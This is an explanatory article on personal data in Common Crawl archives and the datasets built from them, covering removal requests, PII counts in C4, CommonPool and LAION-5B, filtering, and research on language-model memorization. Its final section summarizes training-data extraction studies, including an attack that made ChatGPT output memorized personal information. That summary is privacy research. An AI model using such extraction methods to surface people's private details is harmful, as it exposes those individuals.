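# Personal data and privacy in Common Crawl web archives

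## What Common Crawl collects, and how it handles removal requests

Common Crawl is a US nonprofit organization that copies public web pages in bulk and lets anyone download the copies for free. The entrepreneur Gil Elbaz founded it in 2007 for researchers who could not afford to crawl the web themselves. It now has about 18 staff members and an archive of more than 10 petabytes, going back to 2008. According to Common Crawl's *Overview*, more than 12,000 research papers cite the data. The same page reports that, by the Mozilla Foundation's count, at least 64% of 47 large language models (the systems behind chatbots) published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of the archive.

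Many of the pages contain information about people, such as names, email addresses, phone numbers, photographs and CVs. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, so it covers all of these, even when they are already public. Technical studies more often count personally identifiable information (PII), a narrower category of items such as email addresses and identity numbers. Common Crawl does not ask these people before it copies a page. The privacy dispute is over whether appearing on an open page justifies putting someone's information in a permanent public collection, and what that person can do about it afterwards.

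### From a staff page to a model

Suppose a college publishes a staff page for Ruth Amsel, a laboratory technician, with her name, job title and work email address. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, finds the page by following links. Before fetching it, CCBot checks the college's robots.txt, a file in which a website's operator tells crawlers which pages they should not fetch. CCBot also uses any sitemap (a list of a site's pages) listed in robots.txt, as Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains. If the college has not blocked CCBot, the page is eligible for collection. Whether CCBot collects it in a given month is partly luck, because the crawler favors addresses near the well-linked core of the web and copies only a sample of each site, so Amsel's page may be collected in March, missed in April and collected again in May.

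CCBot saves the server's full response in a WARC file, a standard web archive format that holds many page captures per file. Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that the latest crawl contains 2.20 billion pages, fetched between November 6 and 19 from 34.2 million registered domains. About 768 million of the URLs were new to the archive. The pages fill 100,000 WARC files, each with an average of roughly 22,000 captures and 0.9 GiB of compressed data. Common Crawl also extracts the plain text of the pages into a parallel set of files, so Amsel's email address is now stored in at least two places.

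Common Crawl publishes an index that lists which WARC file holds the capture of a given web address. Someone who knows the address of the staff page can use it to find the capture quickly. The index cannot be searched by name, so Amsel would have to search the text itself to find out whether she appears anywhere in the archive. November's text alone is 6 TiB compressed.

A derived dataset is a training dataset that others make by selecting and cleaning material from the archive. Google built C4, one of the best known, in 2019 by running quality filters over a single Common Crawl snapshot. If Amsel's page passes filters like those, a copy of her name and email address goes into a file that Common Crawl does not control, and then into the training data of a model, which may or may not retain them.

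*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) describes how images reach users of CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion image–text pairs. CommonPool's curators extracted image links and captions from Common Crawl snapshots from 2014 to 2022 and released them in a table. Each user then runs a script that downloads the pictures from the original websites. If the college deletes Amsel's portrait, later users cannot download it from that link, but the caption stays in the table and earlier downloads survive. Deleting her staff page does not remove its text from the archive, because Common Crawl stores the text itself.

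Common Crawl's *Privacy Policy* (April 3, 2025) states that the organization gathers names, contact information such as email addresses and phone numbers, and any other personal data that is freely available online. "Freely available" means that anyone in the world can reach the content without a login or a paywall. Common Crawl also states that it uses this data only to make it available in its repositories. That rules out profiling or advertising by Common Crawl itself, but anyone who downloads the files can still use the data for other purposes.

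### The case for the archive and the case against it

Crawling the web at this scale takes money and infrastructure, and companies that have both could still collect the data without Common Crawl. Common Crawl's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025) argues that the organization opens up information that would otherwise stay in corporate or institutional hands, and that the public should have a shared historical record of the web. Researchers have used the data to study misinformation, public health and machine translation, often in work unrelated to AI. Common Crawl is also a partner in the End of Term Web Archive, which preserves US federal websites during presidential transitions in case their owner, the government, deletes them.

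Privacy is also an argument for publishing training datasets. Hong and colleagues could look for passport numbers and CVs in CommonPool because its curators had published it. Companies that train commercial models often do not disclose their training data, so outsiders cannot audit it.

Common Crawl says that CCBot identifies itself, obeys robots.txt and stays out of password-protected areas, and that the organization honors removal requests made in good faith. Its engineer Sebastian Nagel listed further precautions in reply to Hanna (2022), in the public forum thread *Datasheet, copyright, or privacy information for Common Crawl?* To keep sensitive data out of the archive, he wrote, CCBot samples sites instead of copying them whole, follows only public links, and uses no cookies, web forms or disguised identity. These precautions keep the crawler away from pages that the public can't open,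 but they don't protect Amsel, whose page is public. Nagel also confirmed that Common Crawl had no datasheet, the document in which a dataset's makers describe its contents and risks.

In *The Great Scrape*, the legal scholars Solove and Hartzog (2025) argue that whether a stranger can open a page is the wrong test for privacy. People who put information online usually have an audience and a purpose in mind, and sharing it with that audience is not consent to every later use by anybody. Amsel's email address is on the page so that students can book equipment. The college put it there, and she may have had no say in it.

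Solove and Hartzog base much of their case on obscurity. Most facts about a person's life reach only a few people, who soon forget them, and people rely on this. In one of their examples, people take the trash out in their pajamas because they expect hardly anyone to see them. Finding and combining scattered facts used to take effort, which scraping removes. A staff page, a race result and an old comment on a local news site reveal little separately, but a bulk copy lets someone find all of them with one search. Solove and Hartzog argue that people cannot sensibly weigh this risk each time they post something.

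They also do not think that opting out repairs the damage. A right to delete is of little use to people who do not know who holds their data, and a general notice on a scraper's own website will reach few of them. They describe robots.txt as a courtesy with no legal force. The website's operator writes that file, so the people who appear on the pages have no direct say in it. Hong and colleagues point out that many sites began to restrict AI crawlers only from 2023 on, after the last of the snapshots that went into CommonPool.

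Solove and Hartzog accept that web search, journalism, archiving and research depend on scraping. Instead of a ban, they propose that the law require a legitimate basis for scraping, encourage it in the public interest and restrict harmful uses. Their disagreement with Common Crawl is therefore fairly specific, and concerns the release of data to anyone for any purpose. Common Crawl's terms of use did forbid mining the data for PII, as forum member Tom Morris pointed out in the 2022 thread, but enforcement seems difficult. When a journalist asked executive director Rich Skrenta about merely requiring users to credit the archive, he answered, "We can't police that whole thing," in a remark that the trade outlet PPC Land reprinted.

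The critics seem right that most of the research benefits do not depend on unrestricted downloads. But registration and vetting would require staff that Common Crawl does not have, and would probably turn away some of the small users it was founded to serve.

### What happens when someone asks for removal

Suppose Amsel learns of the capture and writes to Common Crawl. Under the privacy policy she must give the full address of every web page on which she believes her data appear, or the organization will not process the request. She must identify herself, and may have to prove her identity. Common Crawl then promises reasonable efforts to find the data. It may decline requests that are repetitive or systematic, that take disproportionate technical effort, that endanger other people's privacy, or that would be extremely impractical, as with data on backups. It may also keep the data for legal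 reasons or for "legitimate business purposes". The policy contains no deadline for individuals' requests and no definition of what a successful one leads to. (Whether the GDPR's right to erasure demands more is a separate, legal question.)

Requiring web addresses makes sense given how the index works, but it puts the burden on the person requesting removal, as Solove and Hartzog predicted. Amsel can supply the address of her staff page if she remembers it. She is much less likely to know about a conference program from 2017 or another site that copied the college's directory.

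The effect of Amsel's removal request depends on what Common Crawl does. It can stop CCBot from fetching the page again, but earlier captures stay in the archive. It can also hide the index entry so that a search for the page's URL returns nothing, but the WARC file is unchanged, and anyone who downloads whole files still receives the page. Common Crawl publishes lists of all the files in each crawl for this kind of bulk use, so dataset builders don't need the index. Hiding the entry may therefore stop an acquaintance from finding the page, but it hardly affects model training. To remove Amsel's email address from the archive, Common Crawl would have to replace the WARC file with a new version that omits her capture, and do the same for the extracted text.

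Common Crawl says it responds to removal requests by blocking and hiding content, and that it does not rewrite its WARC files. Its stated reason is that these files are immutable and that editing them after publication would break their integrity.

In an Atlantic investigation published on November 4, 2025, and summarized by PPC Land, Alex Reisner followed up removal requests from news publishers. The New York Times asked Common Crawl to remove its content in July 2023. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, the newspaper counted at least 16 million records from its websites in the archive. In November 2023, a spokesperson said the Times was pleased that Common Crawl had complied. The Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers and other rights-holders, asked for its members' content to be removed in July 2024, and that December Common Crawl's attorney wrote that approximately 50% of it was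 gone. Other publishers were told that 50%, then 70%, then 80% of their content had been removed.

Reisner found large quantities of Times and Danish articles still in the archive. The storage system logs when each file last changed, and no content file appeared to have been modified since 2016. The search tool on Common Crawl's website showed "no captures" for nytimes.com in every crawl from 2013 through 2022, although most of those crawls contained Times articles. The tool gave similarly wrong results for more than 1,000 other domains. At least one publisher had used it and concluded that its content was no longer in the archive.

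Common Crawl replied the same day and denied lying to anyone. It wrote that the search tool is for efficient lookup, not for legal confirmation of a removal, and that "no captures" reflects how it generates the indices. It added that nobody there had ever called the removal work instantaneous or complete.

The two accounts agree that nobody had edited the files. Skrenta had told Reisner, "You can't delete anything from it," referring to the file format. The percentages are hard to reconcile with this, since half of the Danish material cannot have been removed from files that never changed. The figures may have counted addresses hidden from the index, in which case the attorney's wording was badly misleading. Skrenta did not answer when Reisner asked where the numbers came from, and Common Crawl's reply does not mention them.

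Reisner's findings on paywalls also apply to personal data. Many news sites send the full article to the browser and only then run a script that checks for a subscription. CCBot never runs scripts, a precaution Nagel listed, so it captures the whole article. For the same reason, it would capture a phone number that a page uses a script to hide.

A WARC file is an ordinary file that its owner can replace, so "immutable" overstates the obstacle to removal. Nagel wrote in 2022 that newer versions of some Common Crawl data replace older ones, but did not specify which data. The main difficulty is the amount of work, which depends on who is asking. At November's file sizes, removing a staff page captured in twenty crawls would mean rewriting twenty files, about 18 GiB in all, plus the matching text files and index entries. Sixteen million newspaper articles are probably spread across a large share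 of the archive. Carrying out one individual's request in full therefore takes far less work than carrying out a big publisher's, though requests from many individuals could add up.

Project Timestamper's *Timestamping a giant record of the Web* (2026) announced in October that the project had recorded on the Bitcoin blockchain cryptographic fingerprints covering all 339 billion of Common Crawl's captures, so anyone can detect an alteration made after September 26, 2026. Common Crawl can still rewrite a file. But each fingerprint covers a block of up to 3,000 index entries, so deleting one entry would presumably spoil the check for its neighbors unless somebody keeps the old block. This gives Common Crawl another reason not to alter its archives. The fingerprints would also let an outsider confirm that a promised deletion had happened, which the publishers could not easily do.

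### Publishers' requests and individuals' requests

On September 17, 2025, Common Crawl (2025) began publishing every legal opt-out request it had received, because many users of the data did not know about the requests. The registry, which the website's menu now calls the "Opt-Out Ledger", includes the BBC, The Guardian and Reuters, and one submission from a trade association covers more than 900 news sites. Dataset builders can filter against the list, but the announcement does not require them to. A public entry does no harm to a publisher, but it could defeat the purpose of a private person's request, since a list of pages that people want forgotten also helps others find those pages. Common Crawl describes the registry in terms of publishers' requests and does not explain whether it would list an individual's.

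The dispute continued despite the registry. Tobitt (2026) reported in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* that Digital Content Next, a trade body for digital publishers, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter demanding that it stop scraping members' protected content and remove what it already had. The trade body alleged that Common Crawl had in some instances confirmed it was complying, then claimed after long delays that the cost of overcoming technical problems prevented it from doing so. The trade body's lawyers are examining whether such statements amount to misrepresentation. If the allegation is accurate, it supports the view that the barrier to rewriting the archive is cost rather than the file format. Skrenta declined to comment on the letter.

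These are copyright disputes, brought by organizations that have lawyers and know their own web addresses. They show the most that a removal request has achieved, and Common Crawl is unlikely to edit files for Ruth Amsel after declining to edit them for The New York Times. No public record appears to exist of how many individuals write to Common Crawl, how many get an address blocked or hidden, or how often Common Crawl turns them away because of the effort involved. In *Q2 2026 Update*, a forum post from June, Skrenta (2026) reported that work on the registry was continuing and did not mention individuals' requests. The privacy policy was still dated April 2025 in late November, so the published conditions had apparently not changed.

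Skrenta's best-known answer to the publishers, given to The Atlantic, was that they should not have put their articles online if they did not want them there. This answer fits individuals poorly because the person whom data describe is often not the person who uploads them, a distinction Hong and colleagues make. For example, Amsel's employer put her email address on the internet.

Even rewriting a WARC file would leave other copies in place. Since April 2026 Common Crawl has mirrored selected crawls on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing datasets and models, so data in those crawls has to be deleted from two hosts. Common Crawl cannot delete data from past downloads or derived datasets. Hong and colleagues describe a person who found their medical records in LAION-5B, a dataset of 5 billion image–text pairs built from Common Crawl, and wanted them taken down. One of the dataset's creators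 replied that the website hosting the pictures was responsible for removing them, because the curators "are not hosting any of these images".

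## How much personal data the derived datasets contain

Derived datasets are too large for anyone to read. C4 has about 365 million documents, and CommonPool has 12.8 billion image–text pairs. To estimate how much personal data these datasets contain, researchers have to search them automatically and then check a small part of the results by hand. The estimates depend heavily on what the search looks for and how often it is wrong.

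### Email addresses and phone numbers in text

*What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) searched ten training datasets for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, which identify devices on the internet. The search used regular expressions, which are patterns that describe the form of a piece of text. The phone pattern matches ten digits in groups of three, three and four, the North American layout. Another rule discards matches that have "ISBN", "DOI" or "#" nearby, because those are probably book or document numbers.

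The phone pattern also matches many ten-digit strings that aren't phone numbers. In C4 it matched a property reference number, and in mC4-en, the English part of a multilingual successor to C4, it matched a figure for a computer's memory use. To correct for such errors, the researchers checked 100 matches of each kind from each dataset by hand, or all of them if the sample held fewer. They then multiplied the raw count by the precision, which is the share of matches that are correct. In mC4-en the phone pattern matched 6.16 billion strings, and 66% of the checked matches were phone numbers, so the estimate is about 4.07 billion. The paper's often-repeated figure of 4 billion phone numbers therefore already includes the correction.

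If 66 in a sample of only 100 are right, the true share is probably between 56% and 75%, which puts the total between about 3.5 and 4.6 billion.

The table gives results for four datasets built from Common Crawl. OSCAR is another collection of web text. LAION-2B-en is the English part of LAION-5B, so its text consists of image captions. The last column shows the estimated number of phone numbers divided by the dataset's size in tokens, which are roughly words.

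| Dataset | Estimated email addresses | Phone pattern matches | Precision for phones | Estimated phone numbers | Phone numbers per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 7.6 million | 21.4 million | 92% | 19.7 million | 128 |
| OSCAR | 62.8 million | 117.8 million | 91% | 107.2 million | 225 |
| mC4-en | 201 million | 6.16 billion | 66% | 4.07 billion | 1,505 |
| LAION-2B-en | 0.6 million | 14.7 million | 7% | 1.0 million | 35 |

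C4 has roughly one phone number for every 20 documents, and mC4-en has about one per document. Size explains only part of the difference, since mC4-en also has about 12 times as many phone numbers per token. (The paper's own per-token figures make this gap look about a hundred times wider, but they appear to divide the counts for C4, OSCAR and mC4-en by one another's token totals. With the right totals, OSCAR rather than mC4-en has the most email addresses per token.)

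These are counts of occurrences. C4's 19.7 million phone numbers do not belong to 19.7 million people, because some are the numbers of government offices and companies, and a number in a website's footer is counted once for every page the crawler collected from that site. However, C4 also contains many near-identical pages from a reverse phone lookup site, each with a different number.

In the archive itself, occurrences can far exceed distinct items. Leon (2025), in *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, reports that the company Truffle Security ran its own scanner over all 2.67 billion pages of Common Crawl's December 2024 crawl. The scanner looked for passwords and API keys, the codes that let one program use another's service. It tried each one on the relevant service and counted only those that worked, so false positives were hardly a problem.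 It found 11,908 working secrets on 2.76 million pages, an average of more than 200 pages per secret. One key appeared 57,029 times.

Most of these secrets probably belong to businesses, so the scan is little help in estimating the quantity of personal data. But nearly 1,500 of them were keys to Mailchimp, an email marketing service, and Leon warns that attackers could use them to extract data or send phishing emails. Leon also argues that redacting secrets is not Common Crawl's job, since website developers put them on the pages. That argument is easier to accept for keys than for personal data such as dates of birth, which nobody can revoke or replace after a leak. Truffle Security contacted the most affected vendors and got several thousand keys revoked or replaced.

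The counts also leave out everything the patterns missed. Elazar and colleagues did not estimate recall, the share of real items that a search finds, because that would require reading a large sample of documents in full. Their phone pattern doesn't match London numbers, for example. They did not look for names, street addresses, illnesses or criminal records, because these have no fixed format. On Ruth Amsel's staff page, their search would find only the email address. The figures therefore understate the amount of personal data, although they overstate the number of people.

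### What the text searches turn up

Subramani, Luccioni and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Personal Information in Training Corpora*, drew up a list of what a complete search would have to cover. They compared legal definitions from several countries and sorted personal information into six classes:

- characteristics from birth, such as nationality
- statuses that people acquire during life, such as immunization status
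- membership of social groups, such as a team or university
- strings of characters that identify someone, such as an email address or bank account number
- records, such as health or financial files
- details of a situation, such as a time or GPS location

They also defined four levels of risk. Information is low-risk if it applies to a large group of people, and extreme-risk if it identifies one person and reveals something sensitive about them.

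Their own search covered only the identifying strings, in which they included names. They searched C4 and the Pile, a collection of web text, books, scientific papers and other sources, using regular expressions and Presidio, a Microsoft tool that combines patterns with a trained language model. In C4, Presidio detected 19.6 million phone numbers and the regular expressions 22.3 million. Both counts are close to the estimate by Elazar and colleagues, but the studies are not fully independent because the later one adapted its patterns from the earlier one.

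The two methods' counts differ widely for the more dangerous items. Presidio detected 61,405 credit card numbers in C4, and the regular expressions 344,771. The researchers took 200 detections of each type by each method and scored how closely the detected text overlapped with real personal information. Email addresses scored above 98%, but credit card numbers scored only 13% with Presidio and 12% with the regular expressions. An overlap score isn't precision, so it can't be multiplied by the counts to estimate how many detections are real, but scores this low suggest that most of the supposed card numbers are something else.

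The researchers also read the 100 documents in C4 with the most detections, which had between 999 and 6,888 each. Thirty-one were long lists of mobile phone numbers with the owners' full names. Eight were US voter lists with names, addresses and voter identification numbers, and five were logs of bank transactions that gave the account number but not the owner's name. Others contained family trees or company IP addresses. In the remaining 43, the software had wrongly flagged product numbers, ISBNs or map coordinates as personal information. Elsewhere in C4, they found a list of dead people's Social Security numbers, with names and locations.

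Documents like these are rare. About 98% of the documents with any detection had six or fewer, so a page like Amsel's is much more typical of C4 than a leaked phone list. But the phone lists and voter records, which total counts of email addresses don't reveal, are more alarming because they link thousands of people's names to phone numbers and addresses.

### Résumés, identity documents and locations in CommonPool

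Text-matching patterns cannot search photographs, so Hong and colleagues used software to extract any writing from the pictures in a random 0.1% sample of CommonPool. They downloaded the sample, which is 12.8 million image-text pairs, in April 2025. By then 21.4% of the links no longer worked, so people who downloaded the dataset in 2023 hold many pictures that this audit could not examine.

To find résumés, the researchers searched the extracted text for terms such as "curriculum vitae" and "cover letter", which returned 3,634 pictures. They looked through these and kept 805 that were legible and not obviously fake. They then searched online for each person and found 168 résumés that matched a LinkedIn profile, news article or similar page under the same name in at least three details, such as job title, city or graduation year.

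Since the sample is a thousandth of the dataset, 168 résumés scale up to about 168,000. The researchers give a range of 136,000 to 200,000 to allow for sampling error, and their statement that CommonPool has "at least 136,000" such images uses the bottom of that range. The test was strict, because the résumé of a real person with no public profile would fail it. All 805 would scale up to about 800,000, but some of those may be sample résumés for invented people. As with the phone numbers, these are counts of images rather than people, and 20 of the 168 résumés appeared on more than one image hosting site.

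Most of the 168 gave contact details, and many had a photograph and a date of birth. Some disclosed a disability, religion, criminal record or government identification number. Several also contained information about other people, such as the phone numbers of references and the birth dates of the applicants' children.

Hong and colleagues also found credit cards with security codes, driver's licenses, passports and Social Security numbers, but did not estimate totals for these. They traced one Social Security number to a military document posted from a social media account in the same person's name. CommonPool's link led to a copy on a different website, so deleting the original post would not have removed the copy.

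Some captions were as revealing as the pictures. In the sample, 22 captions gave a person's full name and sexual orientation, 42 gave a full name and religion, and 81 gave a full name and race or ethnicity. One captioned photo showed a high school student at a queer event, and came from a news article for which the student had given an interview and supplied it.

Cameras often embed the time, the place and sometimes the owner's name in the image file, where they aren't visible in the picture itself. CommonPool's download script extracts these details for every picture. About 102,000 pictures in the sample had a location tag. The researchers re-examined 5,000 of these and found that 28.6% contained an exact latitude and longitude. Extrapolated to the full dataset, that is roughly 29 million pictures, about 6% of which would also contain a full name.

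### Children and patients in LAION-5B

Human Rights Watch (2024) reported in June that it had found 170 photos of Brazilian children in LAION-5B. A month later, Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024) reported another 190 photos, of Australian children. Many of the children were easy to identify from a caption or web address. One caption gave the full names and ages of two boys, aged three and four, and the name of their preschool. Human Rights Watch found no information about them elsewhere on the internet.

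Many of the photos came from family blogs or school websites and did not appear in online searches. Solove and Hartzog want the law to protect this kind of obscurity. One picture was a still from a YouTube video that its creator had set to "unlisted", so only people with the link could find it. Presumably the link had appeared on some public page.

Human Rights Watch reviewed fewer than 6,000 images, less than 0.0001% of the dataset, and calls its count a significant undercount. That must be right, but nobody can calculate the size of the undercount. Hong and colleagues could multiply their results by a thousand because their sample was random, but the Human Rights Watch reports do not describe a random sample. If the researchers went looking for children, children's photos would make up a far larger share of the images they reviewed than of the whole dataset.

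LAION, the German nonprofit that made the dataset, removed the links. It had already withdrawn LAION-5B in December 2023, after a Stanford researcher found links to suspected child sexual abuse material, and was preparing a cleaned version. That version, which LAION (2024) released in August as Re-LAION-5B, also leaves out the family and school photos. Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024) counts children and confirms that the photos it reported are gone. LAION instead counts links, and says that only some of the 399 reported links led to private information but that it removed every match as a precaution.

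A dataset builder can delete personal data when somebody supplies the links. Here Human Rights Watch, a large human rights organization, did the searching, and it covered only a tiny part of the dataset. People who already have the old version can compare it with the new one and delete whatever was removed. LAION urged them to switch to the new version but cannot force them to. The photos also stay on the original websites, and LAION told Human Rights Watch to encourage the families to take them down.

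An artist known as Lapine appears to be the person who found medical records in LAION-5B and whom one of the dataset's creators referred to the website hosting them. According to The Decoder's *Patient images in LAION datasets are only a sample*, Lapine searched the dataset in September 2022 and found two photos of her face that a doctor had taken in 2013. She had signed a form that allowed their use only in her medical file. The doctor died in 2018, and she believes someone stole the pictures afterwards. Scientific American notes that Ars Technica confirmed her account and found medical photographs of thousands of other people in the same dataset.

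LAION had a procedure for removal requests, but it applied only to pictures linked to identifying data such as a name, phone number or address, so a recognizable face was not enough. Lapine's pictures had no such data, and The Decoder thought a request would probably fail. The rule left her only the hosting website to complain to, though she had never dealt with it and did not know how it got the pictures.

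### What filters remove

The filters that dataset builders apply before release often target something other than personal data. C4's builders removed pages with obscene words, placeholder text or fewer than five sentences, and none of those rules would catch a staff page.

FineWeb is a more recent text dataset, made from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, and its makers did apply a privacy filter. As *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) explains, they anonymized email addresses and public IP addresses in the released version. Suppose a page contains this invented line:

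> Ruth Amsel, 14 Tanner Row, Millbridge, r.amsel@college.example

A filter with those two rules would turn it into something like this:

> Ruth Amsel, 14 Tanner Row, Millbridge, [email address removed]

Her name and home address remain, and the address is arguably the most sensitive part of the line. A pattern that looks for an @ sign would also have missed her email address if the page had written it as "r.amsel at college dot example", as people do to hide from scrapers.

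The counts for C4 give a rough estimate of what such a filter leaves behind. C4 has about 7.6 million email addresses, 0.8 million IP addresses and 19.7 million phone numbers. Removing the email and IP addresses would leave the phone numbers, which are 70% of these items. It would also leave names, of which Presidio detected 1.44 billion. *EngGPT2* (2026), a paper on a language model developed using the multilingual FineWeb-2, acknowledges that names and phone numbers may remain in the data. FineWeb's makers offer a form for requesting removal.

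There are good reasons for filtering so little. In mC4-en, a phone filter would be wrong about a third of the time and would delete prices, dates or measurements that look like phone numbers. Names are harder to filter. Presidio's overlap score for names in C4 was only 52%, and even a perfect name filter would remove public figures along with private individuals. Hong and colleagues found the names of well-known people in about 113,000 of their 12.8 million samples. A model trained without those names would be much less useful, and software cannot easily tell which people are public figures.

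Builders could also drop every document with hundreds of detections, which would remove the phone lists and voter records that Subramani and colleagues found. Many of the other documents removed would be lists of product numbers, which are probably unnecessary for training a language model. This filter would not remove Amsel's page, which has one email address.

The main filter for pictures is face blurring. CommonPool's curators ran a free face detector called SCRFD over the dataset and published the position of each detected face, and the download script blurs those areas by default. In the curators' own tests, SCRFD found about 91% of faces, while Amazon's commercial detector, Rekognition, found 94%.

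Hong and colleagues ran Rekognition on 100,000 random pictures. In 1,445 of them, it detected a face where SCRFD had detected none. The researchers checked these by hand and found that 854 showed real people; the rest were drawings or mistakes. At that rate, SCRFD would have found no face in about 109 million pictures of real people out of 12.8 billion, with a range of 100 to 119 million. The true number is probably higher, since Rekognition misses faces too, and the researchers did not count pictures in which SCRFD had found some faces but not all.

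Most of the missed faces covered less than 400 square pixels (about 20 by 20), and few people could recognize anyone from those alone. But 52 of the 854 pictures came with a name, and 48 showed a young child. The curators found that models trained on the blurred pictures could still guess a person's race and gender much better than chance. Anyone who downloads CommonPool can also turn the blurring off and use the published positions to cut out every face that SCRFD found.

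## Whether models reproduce personal data from their training sets

A language model does not store its training data as files that someone could search for Ruth Amsel. It consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the model is good at predicting the next token of a text. Most of what it learns is general, such as what a staff page usually looks like. But models also memorize, which means that they retain some specific passages closely enough to reproduce them. Extraction means getting a model to output such a passage. (Whether memorization makes the model itself personal data is a legal question.)

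A chatbot could also give out Amsel's email address without having memorized it. If it has a search tool, it may find the address on her staff page on the live web. Removing her from the training data would not prevent this, though taking the page down eventually would. The chatbot may also guess the address, because many colleges form addresses from an initial and a surname. Memorization experiments test models without a search tool, but guessing is harder to rule out, and researchers disagree about how much of the measured leakage it explains.

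### How researchers test for memorization

In the standard test, the tester gives the model the beginning of a passage from its training data and checks whether the model continues the passage word for word. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) explains that the model always picks the most probable next token in this test, so a single attempt gives a yes-or-no result. For Amsel, the tester would enter her staff page up to the words "Email address" and see what the model writes next.

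In normal use, chatbots choose among the probable tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) therefore measures how many attempts an extraction takes. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − q)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. With q = 0.01 and n = 100, that is about 63%. The standard test could easily record an address with these odds as safe. A stranger who made the hundred attempts would still have to work out which answer was right.

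Very small values of q have no practical meaning. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, calculate that a passage with q = 10^−21 would take about 3 × 10^21 attempts to extract with 95% probability. At a thousand attempts per second, they would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues propose calling a passage extractable only if a realistic number of attempts would produce it.

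They also measured how often a model matches a passage by guessing rather than from memory. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2, an open model, and 5,000 from articles written after its training data ended. When the continuation had to match for 10 tokens, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages, but also about 1.84% of the new ones, which it could not have memorized. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and at most 0.04%. This is a problem for research on personal data, because email addresses and phone numbers are often only about 10 tokens long, and matches that short are unreliable evidence of memorization.

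### Early extractions

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated a large amount of text with OpenAI's GPT-2, picked out 1,800 samples that seemed likely to contain memorized text, and confirmed that 604 did. Of these, 32 included contact details, half of them for private individuals. GPT-2's training data came from pages that Reddit users had linked to, not from Common Crawl.

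*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that memorization increases with model size, how often a text appears in the training data, and the length of the prompt. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, had memorized at least 1% of its training data.

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) got ChatGPT to output training text instead of its usual replies. For about $200, they obtained more than 10,000 different memorized passages, and 16.9% of the outputs they tested contained memorized personal information. The training that turns a model into a chatbot had evidently hidden the memorized text without removing it. The 16.9% figure comes from a deliberate attack, so it does not show how often ordinary users saw such information.

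### Planted biographies

These studies could only use text that was already in the training data. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) controlled the repetition by inserting biographies of invented people into text from DCLM, a dataset filtered from Common Crawl. The biographies included details such as a birth date, university, occupation and email address. They inserted each biography 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, chosen at random, then trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens.

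With 16 copies, the 8-billion-parameter model with the smaller training set supplied a missing detail with almost 100% accuracy when the prompt contained most of the rest of the biography. In some of these tests, the model only had to choose the right answer from a short list. Accuracy fell considerably when the prompt gave only the name, except for email addresses, which the researchers could reconstruct with high accuracy from every kind of prompt.

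Biographies inserted only once into the training data were hard to detect. The researchers ran membership tests, which use a model's behavior to infer whether a text was in its training data. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For the 8-billion-parameter model with the larger training set, the best method scored 0.57 on biographies inserted once, 0.69 on those inserted four times, 0.90 at 16 times and 1.0 at 64.

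This is reassuring for someone whose details appear once, but less so for Amsel if Common Crawl captured her staff page in twenty monthly crawls and a dataset builder combined them without removing the duplicates. Varied wording would not protect her either. Models that Wei and colleagues trained on paraphrased biographies also output the details. When the biographies were repeated many times, the larger model answered prompts containing only a name better after training on paraphrases than on exact copies. A staff page, a conference program and a directory entry might therefore together increase the risk, as repeated copies of one page would.

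Models memorized less from the same number of copies when trained on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion, and the final model did not memorize biographies that appeared only in the first quarter of training. Commercial models train on much more text (15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3), which should dilute Amsel's page further. But many are much larger than the Hubble models, and the larger Hubble models memorized text after fewer repetitions. The experiment doesn't show which effect is stronger at that scale. Developers could reduce memorization by putting sensitive pages early in training, but they would first have to find them.

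### Real email addresses and phone numbers

For *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026), Subramani, Ghate and Diab collected 483 email addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers from the Pile and checked each by hand. They then gave Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile, up to 80 tokens of the text before each item. The version with 6.9 billion parameters reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly, including almost 20% of the email addresses but less than 5% of the phone numbers.

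Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, found much less reproduction of personal data. They ran tests in 32 languages on models trained on mC4, the Common Crawl dataset with billions of phone numbers. Given the 100 preceding tokens, the largest model reproduced 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. It could have guessed most of these from the prompt, which often contained a name or organization that suggested the email address, or a fax number that differed from the phone number by only a digit or two. When the prompt contained few such clues, the model got almost nothing right. When the researchers supplied a name and asked for the email address, about 0.06% of attempts succeeded, mostly with Gmail addresses built from the name.

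The two studies used different models, datasets and ways of choosing items, so the gap between 13.6% and about 1% has no single explanation. Subramani and colleagues did not exclude items that Pythia could have guessed, so their figure probably overstates memorization. Luo and colleagues' correction may go too far, since a model can memorize an address that it could also have guessed. For Amsel, whether a chatbot memorized or guessed her address matters mainly for the remedy. If it gives a stranger the address, she gets the unwanted email either way. But if it guessed the address, deleting her from the training data would not have helped, and the stranger could probably have guessed it too.

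A model can leak personal data even when the prompt contains no information about the person. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports prompting GPT-J 5,000 times with a blank email header. On average, the replies contained 374 different addresses from the emails of the bankrupt energy company Enron, which are part of the model's training data. Many of these addresses presumably appear in multiple email headers, so this result fits the Hubble finding on repetition.

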